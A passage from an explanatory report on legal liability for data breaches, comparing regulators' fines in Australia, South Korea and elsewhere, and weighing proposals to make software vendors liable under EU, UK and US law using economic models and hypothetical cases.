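Two larger cases are awaiting trial. In *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*, the OAIC accuses the telecoms company of failing to protect the data of about 9.5 million people up to September 2022. The regulator's case against the health insurer Medibank concerns 9.7 million people and a period ending in October 2022, according to ITPro's *Australian health insurance firm Medibank under fire over security blunders*. Both periods ended before the new maximums took effect. At A$19 a person, Optus would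 pay about A$180 million, but a court need not scale the penalty this way. Sinha (2025), in *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*, reported that the Optus trial will start in June 2027. Maguire (2026), in *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*, reported that the Medibank customers' case will go to trial that October, five years after the leaks.

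The number of victims is a poor guide to what a court will order. Cedar News' *Australian watchdog secures $8M Court order against Bendigo and Adelaide, Australia Bank* (2026) reported an $8 million order, or about $31,000 per account, over a 2023 incident in which a hacker got into about 257 customer accounts.

### South Korea

South Korea has recently imposed much larger fines. Its Personal Information Protection Commission fined the mobile carrier SK Telecom 134.8 billion won, about $91 million, in August 2025. The company had neglected encryption, antivirus software and security updates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results*.

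SK Telecom sued in January 2026 to overturn the fine. The same month, it rejected an arbitration proposal to pay each customer 100,000 won (Nam, 2026, *SK Telecom rejects arbitration recommending W100,000 compensation per customer*). The payments would have cost about 2.3 trillion won, seventeen times the fine. Customers who want compensation now have to sue.

In June 2026 the commission fined the online retailer Coupang 624.7 billion won, of which 423.6 billion was for a leak affecting more than 37 million users and the rest for collecting data without consent. Hwang, a reporter for DigitalToday, wrote that Coupang had stored a signing key, which the system uses to recognise genuine logins, in readable form and had not replaced it after an employee with access left. The former employee used the key to forge logins. Hwang also reported that Coupang missed the surge in traffic during the attack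 because its alarms were no more sensitive for pages with personal data than for ordinary product pages.

The commission calculated the fine from Coupang's average annual sales over the three years before the leak, about 30 trillion won, leaving out unrelated services such as food delivery. The maximum at the time was 3 percent of those sales, or about 900 billion won, and Coupang's fine was a little under half of that. Coupang's programme to compensate victims counted slightly in its favour.

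*Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* (Lee, 2026) quoted a business professor who thought Coupang's combined fine for collecting and leaking data might be excessive and would reduce the company's investment. The total was close to the parent company's 2025 operating income of about $473 million, and the part for the leak was about three-fifths of it. Coupang is suing to cancel both fines. In November 2026 a court suspended the fine for collecting data, but another panel refused to suspend the one for the leak (*Court suspends $147.74 mil. fine imposed on Coupang*, The Korea Times, 2026).

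A similar leak could now cost much more. Since 11 September 2026, the maximum penalty has been 10 percent of sales if a company leaks the data of more than 10 million people through intent or gross negligence, if it leaks data again within three years through intent or gross negligence, or if the leak results from ignoring the regulator's order. On the same 30 trillion won of sales, the maximum would be 3 trillion won, or over $2 billion.

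Under the reform, a company that invested in protecting personal data before a leak can also have the base amount of its fine cut by up to 40 percent, according to Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026). On a base of 1 trillion won, the cut would be up to 400 billion won. The regulator will run a guidance period until the end of 2027, so companies may not feel the reform's full effect for some time.

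### How the payments compare with sales and with the harm

The table compares what companies have agreed or been ordered to pay. The sales figures are for a year close to the decision, and Free's are for its parent group, Iliad. The SK Telecom and Coupang fines are still before the courts.

| Case | Payment | People affected | Dollars per person | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax settlement, 2019 | $575 million | 147 million | $3.91 | 17% |
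| Capita fine, 2025 | £14 million | 6.6 million | about $2.80 | 0.6% |
| Free fines, 2026 | €42 million | 24 million contracts | about $2 | 0.4% |
| Australian Clinical Labs penalty, 2025 | A$5.8 million | 223,000 | about $17 | 0.8% |
| SK Telecom fine, 2025 | 134.8 billion won | 23 million | about $4 | 0.8% |
| Coupang leak fine, 2026 | 423.6 billion won | 37 million | about $8.50 | 0.9% |

Outside the United States, every payment in the table is below 1 percent of sales, although the laws allowed several times as much. Equifax paid a larger share because it held an enormous number of records for a company of its size. Tying fines to sales also means that the amount per person may not reflect how sensitive the data was. Duo, a small Korean matchmaking company, leaked the religion and marital history of 427,000 members and paid 1.2 billion won, about 2,800 won per member. Coupang's fine was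 four times as much per person for less intimate data.

In the earlier example, the $600,000 security programme paid for itself only if a leak cost the firm $30 a record under strict liability, or $15 under negligence. Only the Australian laboratory's penalty exceeds $15 a record. The comparison is rough because the example's numbers are invented and real companies also lose business and pay for repairs, though many leaks lead to no payment.

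It is hard to say whether the $4 a person that Equifax paid is less than the harm. If one victim in a thousand loses $1,000 to fraud, the average loss is $1 a person, and Equifax paid too much. If one in fifty does, the average is $20, and it paid far too little. Nobody knows the real proportion, partly because criminals may have taken the same person's details from several companies. In the Equifax case it may be close to zero. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the theft, and the FBI said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the data.

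Leaks also cause harms other than fraud, but the figures for these are judgements about fairness rather than measurements. The Korean arbitration proposal was about $70 a customer, and the German court suggested about $105. If either is roughly right, companies pay a small fraction of the harm they cause. Kesan and Hayes want American courts to recognise a legal duty to secure data and to treat exposure itself as an injury to privacy, which would move American law towards the European position. They also propose a compensation fund for victims.

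### Proposals to raise the price

Soon after the Equifax leak, Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, proposed replacing class actions with a fixed payment to each victim. His article, *To Prevent Another Equifax Breach, Treat Data Leaks Like Oil Spills*, suggests $1,000, for example, compared with an average cost to companies of $158 a record. Because payment would be certain, companies would think more carefully before asking for data and before storing it.

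Equifax would have owed $147 billion under this rule, more than forty years of its sales. Knake saw that companies might gamble on never having a leak, or hide their assets in separate holding companies. He therefore proposed a requirement modeled on the rule for oil tankers, which may enter American waters only with proof that they can pay for a full clean-up. He credits tanker insurers' demands with making ships safer, for example through double hulls. Under his proposal, Congress would set up a process to estimate the cost to society of losing a record, and companies would have to carry insurance for the loss of every record they held.

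The $1,000 charge is the weakest part of the proposal, because Knake gives no calculation behind it. If the true harm is closer to $50, charging $1,000 would lead to the overspending and closures described earlier. Knake would not mind some of the closures, because he thinks it would be good if many companies decided that buying and selling personal data was no longer worth it. The insurance requirement would work with any figure that Congress could defend.

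Under Miller's preferred reform, strict liability for leaks of consumer data, the courts would decide how much companies pay. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence, which is expensive because the company holds the evidence. But most American victims fail earlier, when they have to show an injury. Strict liability would therefore substantially raise what companies pay only if Congress or the courts also decided what a leaked record is worth to someone who has lost no money.

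Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner combined strict liability with a fixed sum in their Data Breach Prevention and Compensation Act of 2018, a bill that covered only credit-reporting agencies and did not pass. An agency would have owed $100 for the first piece of each person's information stolen and $50 for each further piece. The FTC would have collected the money and given half of it to the victims.

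The bill also capped the penalty at half of the agency's sales in the previous year. At $100 a person, Equifax would have owed $14.7 billion, but the cap would have reduced this to about $1.57 billion, nearly three times what it agreed to pay in 2019. That comes to about $11 a person, of which the victim would have received about $5. If an agency had failed to meet the FTC's security standards or had reported the leak late, the bill would have doubled the sums per person and raised the cap to 75 percent of sales, about $2.4 billion for Equifax.

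Under the ordinary cap, Equifax would have reached the maximum penalty after about 16 million victims, and the other 131 million would have added nothing. Deleting half its records would not lower the penalty for a company in that position. Under Knake's insurance rule, the company would pay more for each additional record, but an insurer would have to be willing to cover them all.

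## Should software makers pay for breaches their products allow?

In 2017, thieves stole Equifax's records through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program that companies use to build web applications. Its volunteer developers had released a patch about two months earlier, but Equifax had failed to install it. Equifax paid at least $575 million while the developers paid nothing, and few people would call that unfair. The vendor in the hypothetical clinic case has less of an excuse, because it charged for a program whose login page anyone could bypass and took three months to release a fix after a researcher warned it. Under American law, the vendor would probably not have to pay for the breach either.

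### Why vendors rarely pay

American courts hold vendors responsible for some flaws. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, cites lawsuits that judges allowed to go ahead over physical injuries from a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that stalled a truck in an intersection. When the harm is financial, as it usually is after a data breach or a ransomware attack, Musser finds that vendors face essentially no liability.

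The main obstacle to suing software makers is the economic loss doctrine, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. The doctrine also defeats many claims against data holders, but it protects vendors more completely because most programs control nothing physical and can cause only financial harm. The customer's contract seldom helps, because it is usually a licence that the vendor wrote.

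Licences typically disclaim implied warranties, which are promises about quality that the law adds to a sale unless the contract excludes them. Many also disclaim liability for negligence and limit any damages to the price of the software. Courts routinely enforce these terms, even when the customer could not negotiate them. If the clinic paid $2,500 a year for its file-transfer program and spent $150,000 on the leak, it could hope to recover about $2,500. A customer can still sue over an explicit promise about security, but few vendors make one. Musser quotes the legal scholar Michael Scott, who in 2008 knew of no reported decision clearly holding that a vendor had broken such a promise.

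The patients never accepted the licence. If a toaster had burned them, they could have sued its manufacturer under product liability law without proving negligence. But that law developed for tangible goods, and American courts have mostly treated software as a service. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) cites signs of change in recent rulings that treated the Lyft ride-hailing app and the parental controls in social media apps as products. Such rulings would not help most victims of leaks, because the economic loss doctrine applies to product liability as well.

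Regulators can still act against vendors. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to pursue a claim that SolarWinds, whose software attackers had used to reach thousands of organisations, had misled investors about its security. The judge rejected the argument that existing securities law required the company to have good security. A Washington Legal Foundation (2004) working paper answered early calls for reform by arguing that developers were already responsible for flaws in their products. That is true when patients are burned or companies make false statements, but hardly true of data leaks.

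### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has removed most of these obstacles, but only for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Germany's version will take effect the same day and will cover damage from faulty software and missing security updates, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026).

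Under the directive, software is a product whether the customer downloads it, uses it over the internet or buys it inside a device. Liability is strict, so victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the vendor was careless. The vendor cannot exclude its liability in the licence.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, while the product is still under its control. It also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker, but a court may reduce the compensation if the victim carelessly ignored an available update.

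This is a large change for consumers, but it does little for people whose data leaks. Only individuals can claim, so the clinic cannot. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Its preamble leaves data leaks to data protection law.

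If an attacker exploits a flaw in a home storage device and erases a family's photographs, the manufacturer owes the cost of restoring them, unless the family can restore them free from a backup. Most families would probably mind more if the attacker copied the photographs and published them. But the family would then have lost no data, so the manufacturer would owe nothing under the directive unless somebody suffered one of the other listed harms, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

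Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation from organisations that decide how to use personal data or that process it for others. A vendor that sells a clinic a program but never handles its records does neither. If a faulty login page in that program exposes the records, patients can claim from the clinic for its own failings, but usually not from the vendor.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act relies on regulators rather than lawsuits to hold vendors to account. Its main duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, keep a list of the software components in them, and fix flaws without delay. They will also have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

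The duty to report took effect first, on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour limits, but the final report is due within a month.

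In the clinic case, the reporting duty would begin in June, when the vendor learned of the attack, not in January, when only the researcher had found the flaw. The duty to fix flaws without delay would matter more, because a vendor would have trouble defending a wait until April to repair an open login page.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with sales above €600 million. A vendor with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. A breach of the Act can also help someone who sues under the directive, because courts presume a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

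The EU has one law to compensate victims and another to change vendors' behaviour, and data leaks fall almost entirely under the second.

### Policy in Britain and the United States

Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987 makes producers strictly liable for injuries and some property damage, but it is uncertain whether the Act applies to software. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes counting software and AI systems as products, including when they are downloaded, and compensating people for destroyed or corrupted data. Like the EU's rules, the main proposals include no specific provision for data that someone has only copied.

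The government went a little further on 28 October, when it promised in the budget to consult next year and "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, calls this the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question, although the pledge takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document. Ministers have not said whether they are considering lawsuits, legal duties on vendors or both. They could extend a law that has imposed basic security requirements on makers of consumer smart devices since 2024.

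Pressure to make software vendors liable comes from attacks on businesses. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. In November 2025 a committee of MPs called the lack of vendor liability one of the most pressing threats to economic and national security, and wanted ministers to make a voluntary code of practice for software security legally binding. The Law Commission's proposals aim mainly at consumers, so they would do little about losses like Jaguar Land Rover's. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the House of Lords, puts duties on operators of critical infrastructure and their suppliers, but not on software developers as such.

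The U.S. Congress has not passed the vendor liability law that the Biden administration wanted in 2023. According to The Record, White House staff spent 2024 collecting opinions. Legal experts urged them to rely on lawsuits, while officials considered having a regulator set the standard of care. The staff expected to finish by the end of March 2025, but President Biden left office before then. In late 2025, Musser saw no sign that the Trump administration was interested and thought it might take another major attack on the government to change that.

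Biden had meanwhile used the government's buying power by requiring companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they followed secure development practices. A false attestation could expose them to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. An executive order in January 2025 required suppliers to submit evidence along with the attestation. Martin reports that the Trump administration has since rolled back several secure-software requirements for federal suppliers. The rules covered only vendors that sold to the government, but they were among the few that attached legal consequences to how a vendor developed its code.

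### Why paying users' losses can backfire

Supporters expect liability to make vendors spend more on security, just as it would data holders. But a vendor can also reduce its losses by serving fewer customers.

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses an economic model in which users decide whether to buy a program and whether to install patches. Testing and installing a patch costs money, so many users do not install patches. Each unpatched user makes attacks more dangerous for the others, because attacks can spread between users.

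August and Tunca compared three policies by their effect on welfare, the net value that society gets from the software. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks. Under patch liability, it pays some or all of what users spend on patching. Under a security standard, the government sets a level of security that the vendor must reach during development.

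Making a vendor liable for users' losses does not improve welfare if the vendor cannot change the security of its program. If it can invest in safer code, loss liability can raise both investment and welfare when zero-day attacks are unlikely enough, but it is ineffective when they are likely. Security standards can work better than liability for either losses or patching costs when zero-day attacks are rare. When they are common and patching is not too expensive, the best policy is to make the vendor pay part of the patching costs. A summary of the work, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, attributes the failure of loss liability to the vendor raising its price to restrict use and so limit its exposure, even in cases where it also invests more in security.

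An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this happens. A vendor offers a program at a single price to 100 hospitals, which each value it at $10,000 a year, and 400 clinics, which each value it at $3,000. If all 500 use it, zero-day attacks cost each hospital an average of $4,500 a year and each clinic an average of $500. If only the hospitals use it, attacks have fewer machines to spread through, and each hospital's average loss falls to $1,000.

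Without liability, a clinic will pay at most $2,500, since it expects to lose $500. The vendor sells to everyone at that price and earns $1.25 million, more than the $900,000 it could earn from the hospitals alone. Suppose the vendor must instead pay all losses. If it charges $3,000, everyone buys, and it takes in $1.5 million, pays out $650,000 and keeps $850,000. If it charges $10,000, only the hospitals buy, and it takes in $1 million, pays out $100,000 and keeps $900,000. The vendor therefore charges $10,000, and 400 clinics lose a useful program. The total value of the software, after losses, falls from $1.55 million to $900,000, and the code is as insecure as before.

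Suppose next that the vendor could halve every loss by testing its code more thoroughly. The table shows the total value of the software after losses and testing costs, for two possible costs of testing.

| Rule | Testing costs $200,000 | Testing costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1.55M (sells to all, no testing) | $1.55M (sells to all, no testing) |
| Vendor pays all losses | $1.675M (sells to all, tests) | $0.9M (hospitals only, no testing) |
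| Law requires testing, no liability | $1.675M (sells to all, tests) | $1.575M (sells to all, tests) |

Testing is worth buying at either $200,000 or $300,000, because it prevents $325,000 of losses. Without liability, the vendor won't buy it, because it could raise its price by only $250 and bring in $125,000 more. Loss liability leads the vendor to test if testing costs $200,000, but at $300,000 the vendor does better by no longer selling to the clinics. A testing requirement works at either cost, provided the regulator knows that testing is worth it.

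### What the result depends on

The damage in the example occurs because the vendor charges every customer the same price. A vendor that could charge hospitals $10,000 and clinics $3,000 would keep all of them as customers under loss liability, because each clinic would bring in more revenue than it added in claims. It would also pay for the testing, even at $300,000. Many real vendors sell cheaper editions to small customers, so they have less reason to drop those customers.

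The calculation also includes only the losses of people who buy the program. Customers who expect losses pay less for it, so the vendor bears part of the cost even without liability. But patients have no part in setting that price. If leaks through the program cost each clinic's patients an average of $3,000 a year, on top of the clinic's own $500, the program would do $3,500 of harm at each clinic and only $3,000 of good, and it would be better if a higher price drove the clinics away. August and Tunca's case against loss liability is therefore weakest for data breaches, where much of the harm falls on people who never chose the software.

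Customers in the example also know how risky the program is. If they did not, as in the model by Ahnert and colleagues, a vendor that was not liable would have even less reason to test.

Finally, the risk has to spread between users. In flyingpenguin's *Who Should be Responsible for Software Security?*, a security practitioner complained that August and Tunca had defined a zero-day attack as one "capable of crippling global web infrastructure". That describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A thief who steals data from one server does not endanger the vendor's other customers in the same way. The practitioner also accused August and Tunca of treating patches as the only kind of security investment. That accusation seems wrong, since the vendor in their model can also invest in preventing flaws.

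Their policy of sharing patching costs suits the clinic's case because the attacker in June used a flaw that already had a patch. Liability for losses from zero-day attacks would not have applied. A vendor might have prevented the leak for a few hundred dollars by paying the clinic's technician to install the patch, or by giving a discount to customers who kept their systems up to date.

### Partial liability with a minimum standard

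*Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam 2015) finds that full liability is inefficient even in a model without prices. The vendor can spend money on making attacks harder and on finding bugs before hackers do. If it announces a bug it has found, expert users take precautions when these cost less than the damage they avoid. Other users never take precautions.

Full liability in Lam's model means that the vendor pays for all the damage users suffer, but not for the time and money they spend protecting themselves. Society's expected loss is then

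L(society) = L(vendor) + bαG,

where b is the chance that the vendor finds the bug first, α is the share of users who are experts, and G is the expected cost of the precautions they take. The vendor ignores the last term, which grows as it finds more bugs. It therefore spends too much on finding bugs and, because it expects to catch them later, too little on preventing attacks.

Suppose another round of bug-hunting would cost a vendor $70,000 and prevent $100,000 of damage, but customers would have to spend $50,000 installing the resulting patches. A vendor liable for all the damage would do the work, even though its total cost of $120,000 exceeds the damage prevented. A vendor liable for half the damage would not, because it would save only $50,000. If the bug-hunting cost $40,000 instead, the total cost would be $90,000, and the half-liable vendor would rightly do the work.

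Lowering the vendor's share also weakens its reason to prevent attacks, so Lam combines partial liability with a minimum security standard. If the regulator sets the best standard and the law sets the right share, the vendor spends the best amount on both kinds of spending. Lam notes that full liability alone would also work if it covered users' precautions as well as their damage, which amounts to adding August and Tunca's patch liability. Courts would struggle to measure the hours that thousands of users spent on patches.

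The EU's two laws roughly match Lam's recommendation, since they set a compulsory standard and make vendors pay for only some of the damage. But in Lam's model the vendor pays a share of all users' losses, while under the EU laws liability depends on the type of loss. A vendor pays if a user's photographs are erased, but usually pays nothing if they are published. Nobody has calculated what the vendor's share in Lam's model should be for a real program.

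### Audits in exchange for protection

Biczók and colleagues propose a system that relies more on incentives than on regulation and might suit the United States better. Vendors could have both their development process and the program itself audited. A vendor that passed both audits would have its liability for later flaws waived or capped. If the program passed but the process did not, the vendor might have to pay a large share of the harm. Insurers would use the results to set premiums, and a public repository of certified software would show other developers which components they could safely build on.

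Biczók and colleagues propose audits that cap a vendor's liability, and they describe participation as voluntary, with the possible exception of a minimum product standard. But such an audit is worth buying only if vendors without one are liable, and today most are not. Legislators or courts would first have to stop vendors from disclaiming liability in their licences, the step that vendors resist most. Biczók and colleagues would also forbid the release of software that fails an audit, which would give vendors with doubtful code a good reason to avoid audits if they were optional.

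They test the idea on CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released an update that expected 21 inputs where the program supplied 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the twenty-first input. Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, so when it tried to read memory it should not have, the whole computer crashed. The update disabled an estimated 8.5 million machines, and many needed repair by hand.

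CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a small group of customers first, which was already standard practice. Insurers estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered between $540 million and $1.08 billion. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike cited its contract's limit on damages and blamed Delta's own systems for most of the cancelled flights. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, a more serious failing than ordinary carelessness.

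CrowdStrike's share price fell by 44 percent in the weeks after the crash, then nearly recovered within about two months. Biczók and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to the difficulty of switching to another security product. The recovery also weakens the industry's argument that the market punishes careless vendors.

They argue that their system would have required CrowdStrike to pass the product audit before selling Falcon, and would have given it a strong reason to improve its testing so that it could qualify for capped liability. Microsoft could also have demanded a minimum standard from any program that runs inside the core of Windows. This is plausible, but they do not estimate the chance that an audit would have caught the error. The fault lay partly in an update, and security companies send out updates constantly, so auditors would have needed fast automatic tests of each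 one. If CrowdStrike had passed both audits and the crash had still happened, Delta would have faced a limit on damages much like the one in its contract.

### Outages, crimes and ruinous claims

No data leaked in the CrowdStrike crash, and no criminal was involved. Musser points out that most American proposals would not have made CrowdStrike liable, because they tie liability to flaws that attackers exploit. Musser contrasts this with NotPetya, a Russian-sponsored attack in 2017 that did roughly as much damage, about $10 billion. Hackers had inserted it into accounting software from Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company that almost certainly could not have stopped them but could be liable under the same proposals.

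The comparison is a good argument for covering outages as well as breaches, but a weaker one against liability for breaches, because under a negligence rule Linkos could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Musser's practical worry is more persuasive. If vendors are liable for security flaws but not for crashes, they will rush out patches for minor flaws without testing them properly, and customers will suffer the crashes.

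Industry representatives told The Record that it is unfair to punish a company for flaws that criminals deliberately exploit, a problem that makers of food or cars rarely face. But the law sometimes requires one party to guard against another's crimes. Landlords, for example, must protect tenants from foreseeable crimes, and attacks on internet-facing software are foreseeable. The industry also argues that phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords, does more harm than faulty code. That may be true, and it is a reason to limit how much vendors pay, but it does not excuse a login page that anyone can bypass.

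The size of the possible claims is a more serious objection. A careless clinic leaks only its own patients' records, but a flaw in a popular program can expose every customer's records at once. If the clinic's vendor has 2,000 customers of the same size, attackers who breach them all would take 80 million records. At $50 of harm per record, the vendor would owe $4 billion, which would bankrupt most software companies. Raising damages beyond what a company can pay does little more to improve its behaviour.

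Musser would limit who can sue. The vendor would owe a duty only to people who have a contract with it or something close to one, much as lawyers and other professionals owe a duty to their clients. If each of the 2,000 clinics recovered the $150,000 it spent on the leak, the vendor would still owe $300 million. Patients could sue only their clinics, but if the clinics could then pass on what they owed their patients, the vendor would again face most of the $4 billion. This approach protects vendors from ruin by leaving much of the harm with victims or data holders.

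### Innovation and open source

Vendors also say that no one can write a large program without flaws. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series of essays, argued that this difficulty is a reason for liability. The objection has little force against a negligence rule, which requires only reasonable care, and the EU's strict liability rule accommodates it only in part. By default, a vendor escapes liability under the EU rule if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but few ordinary bugs are that obscure.

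The software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied in Britain against vendor liability, arguing that it would stifle innovation. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told The Record that cars have not been "litigated out of existence". The car industry has survived liability, but software companies, unlike carmakers, depend heavily on free code from volunteers who could never pay damages.

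Both EU laws make allowances for open-source software. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such code into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including the free code. The Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects, such as foundations, and exempts them from fines.

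Biczók and colleagues think this is the right division, because people who accept something free do not expect a guarantee. They also dismiss the fear that liability would stop vendors from using open-source code, since vendors would also be liable for code they wrote themselves. But their own comparison with American charity shops, which refuse even free car seats and cribs to avoid liability for passing them on, suggests that vendors might avoid small projects that nobody has audited. Vendors would then lose some useful code, but liability is supposed to make them look more closely at the free components in their products.

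## How would a court decide that security was negligent?

Most American proposals would make a vendor pay only if it was careless, and a data holder facing a negligence claim can already defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Either way, someone has to decide after the leak how much care was reasonable.

A flaw in the software does not by itself prove negligence. If it did, most of the industry would be negligent, because almost every large program has flaws. Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* cites an analysis in which more than 80 percent of commercial codebases contained a publicly documented flaw and nearly half contained a high-risk one.

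The involvement of a criminal makes the court's decision even harder. Engineers can measure the wind that a bridge has to withstand, but attackers search for weaknesses, so the chance that someone exploits a flaw can go from almost nothing to near certainty within days of a method becoming public. The Hand test weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents, which depends on that chance. The defendant can also argue that the criminal, not the company, caused the loss. According to *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, this is one reason many commentators doubt that product liability suits over insecure software would succeed.

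Two hypothetical cases help in comparing the possible rules. The first is the clinic's login flaw, which the vendor learned of in January and patched in April. The clinic had still not installed the patch when the attacker came in June. The second is a timing flaw. The clinic had installed every patch, but if two people opened records within a few thousandths of a second of each other, one might receive the other's file. The vendor's testers and an outside firm both missed this. An attacker discovered it, sent millions of paired requests and collected the records.

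### Case-by-case negligence

In an American negligence case, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant fell short of it. The jury can take the circumstances into account, so a video game need not be as secure as a medical device.

The login flaw is an easy case against the clinic. At $50 a record, losing 40,000 records does $2 million of harm. If installing the patch cost $500 in technician time, it was worth doing as long as it cut the chance of a leak by more than one in 4,000. The vendor has a slightly better defense, because patches need testing and a hasty one can crash customers' machines. Even so, three months is a long time to repair a login page, and the vendor could have warned the clinic in January to take the server offline. Just Security points out that negligence law sometimes lets a company leave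 a known risk unfixed if it warns users.

For the timing flaw, the jury has to decide with little evidence whether a reasonable vendor would have tested more, or differently. Just Security found hardly any research connecting particular security measures with fewer breaches, and nothing like the randomised trials of medicine. "DeWitt" clauses in some software licences make the shortage worse by restricting researchers from publishing comparisons of security tools. The jury therefore relies on the parties' paid experts, who often cite work by forensic firms that the defendant hired after the breach. Musser's *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (2025) reports that many participants in the debate appear worried about trusting judges and juries with the standard.

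A simpler rule would hold vendors liable for shipping software with known flaws. Under this rule, the vendor would be liable for the login flaw if it had kept selling the program after January, but it would not be liable for the timing flaw. Just Security objects that the rule rewards companies for not looking for flaws. Researchers tend to find flaws in popular components, so a vendor could comply by building on obscure ones that nobody has examined. A vendor that never audited its code would also be safer in court than one that audited it and was slow to make repairs.

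### The product-defect test

The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) reports that law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argue that product liability is a better basis for a federal law than negligence. Under their approach, the court would examine the program rather than the vendor's conduct. It would ask whether the vendor could and should have chosen a different design "in light of knowable risks and feasible alternatives", in their test as quoted by Lawfare. Following industry standards or keeping a record of diligent work would not by itself clear the vendor.

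The login page clearly fails this test, because programmers have known for decades how to stop text typed into a login box from bypassing the password check. The vendor therefore sold a defective program, regardless of what it did after January. The test does not cover the clinic's neglect, because the clinic made no product, so a court would have to apply ordinary negligence to decide the clinic's share of the blame.

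For the timing flaw, the result depends on how the court describes the risk. Programmers have long known that simultaneous requests can mix up records, but nobody knew that this program contained such an error. The vendor is likely to lose if the court asks whether the general risk was knowable, but will probably win if it asks about this particular error. The alternative design is just as debatable. The program could have handled one request at a time, which would have removed the flaw but made the program much slower, so the court would again have to apply the Hand test and weigh the lost speed against the harm.

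So the defect test still requires the hard judgement. In practice, it helps victims because they can argue largely from the program itself and need less of the vendor's internal correspondence.

### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, finds that warranty, negligence and product liability all lead to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He proposes a floor, which is a set of rules naming defects that no product may contain, and a safe harbour for vendors that develop their software carefully enough. Courts would judge the cases in between.

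Dempsey thinks existing guidance on secure development is too vague to support liability, because it describes how developers should work rather than what the software must be like. He would base the minimum standard partly on a list of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains for the US government. Regulators would write the detailed rules around flaws that are common and routinely exploited (Livesay, 2024, *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*).

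The login flaw would fail any sensible minimum security standard. The trial would be short, and the vendor would owe damages even if its development process was excellent.

MITRE's list has more than 900 entries, including timing errors. If legislators adopted the whole list as the floor, the vendor would be strictly liable for the timing flaw, even though two teams of testers had missed it. The floor therefore has to depend on how easily a tester could find a flaw, as well as on its type. MITRE's 2007 paper *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* proposes a similar test. It calls a flaw unforgivable only if the most obvious attacks on the most heavily used parts of a program would expose it, so that even an unskilled attacker could break in within minutes. The login flaw fits that description, but the timing flaw does not.

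The vendor in the timing case would then rely on the safe harbour, and its two rounds of testing might be enough to qualify. A vendor that had tested the same program once, fairly well, would fall between the floor and the safe harbour, and a jury would have to decide its case on the same poor evidence as before. Dempsey's scheme therefore settles only the easy cases. That is still a considerable gain if attackers mostly use easy flaws, which is a reason to base the floor on the flaws they routinely exploit.

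### Standards written by regulators

A regulator can also set the standard in advance. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, usually within two weeks for newer ones. Under a similar rule for clinics, going two months without the patch would clearly be a violation. For the timing flaw, the rule could specify the testing required of the vendor, and a vendor that had done it would not be liable. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes roughly this approach.

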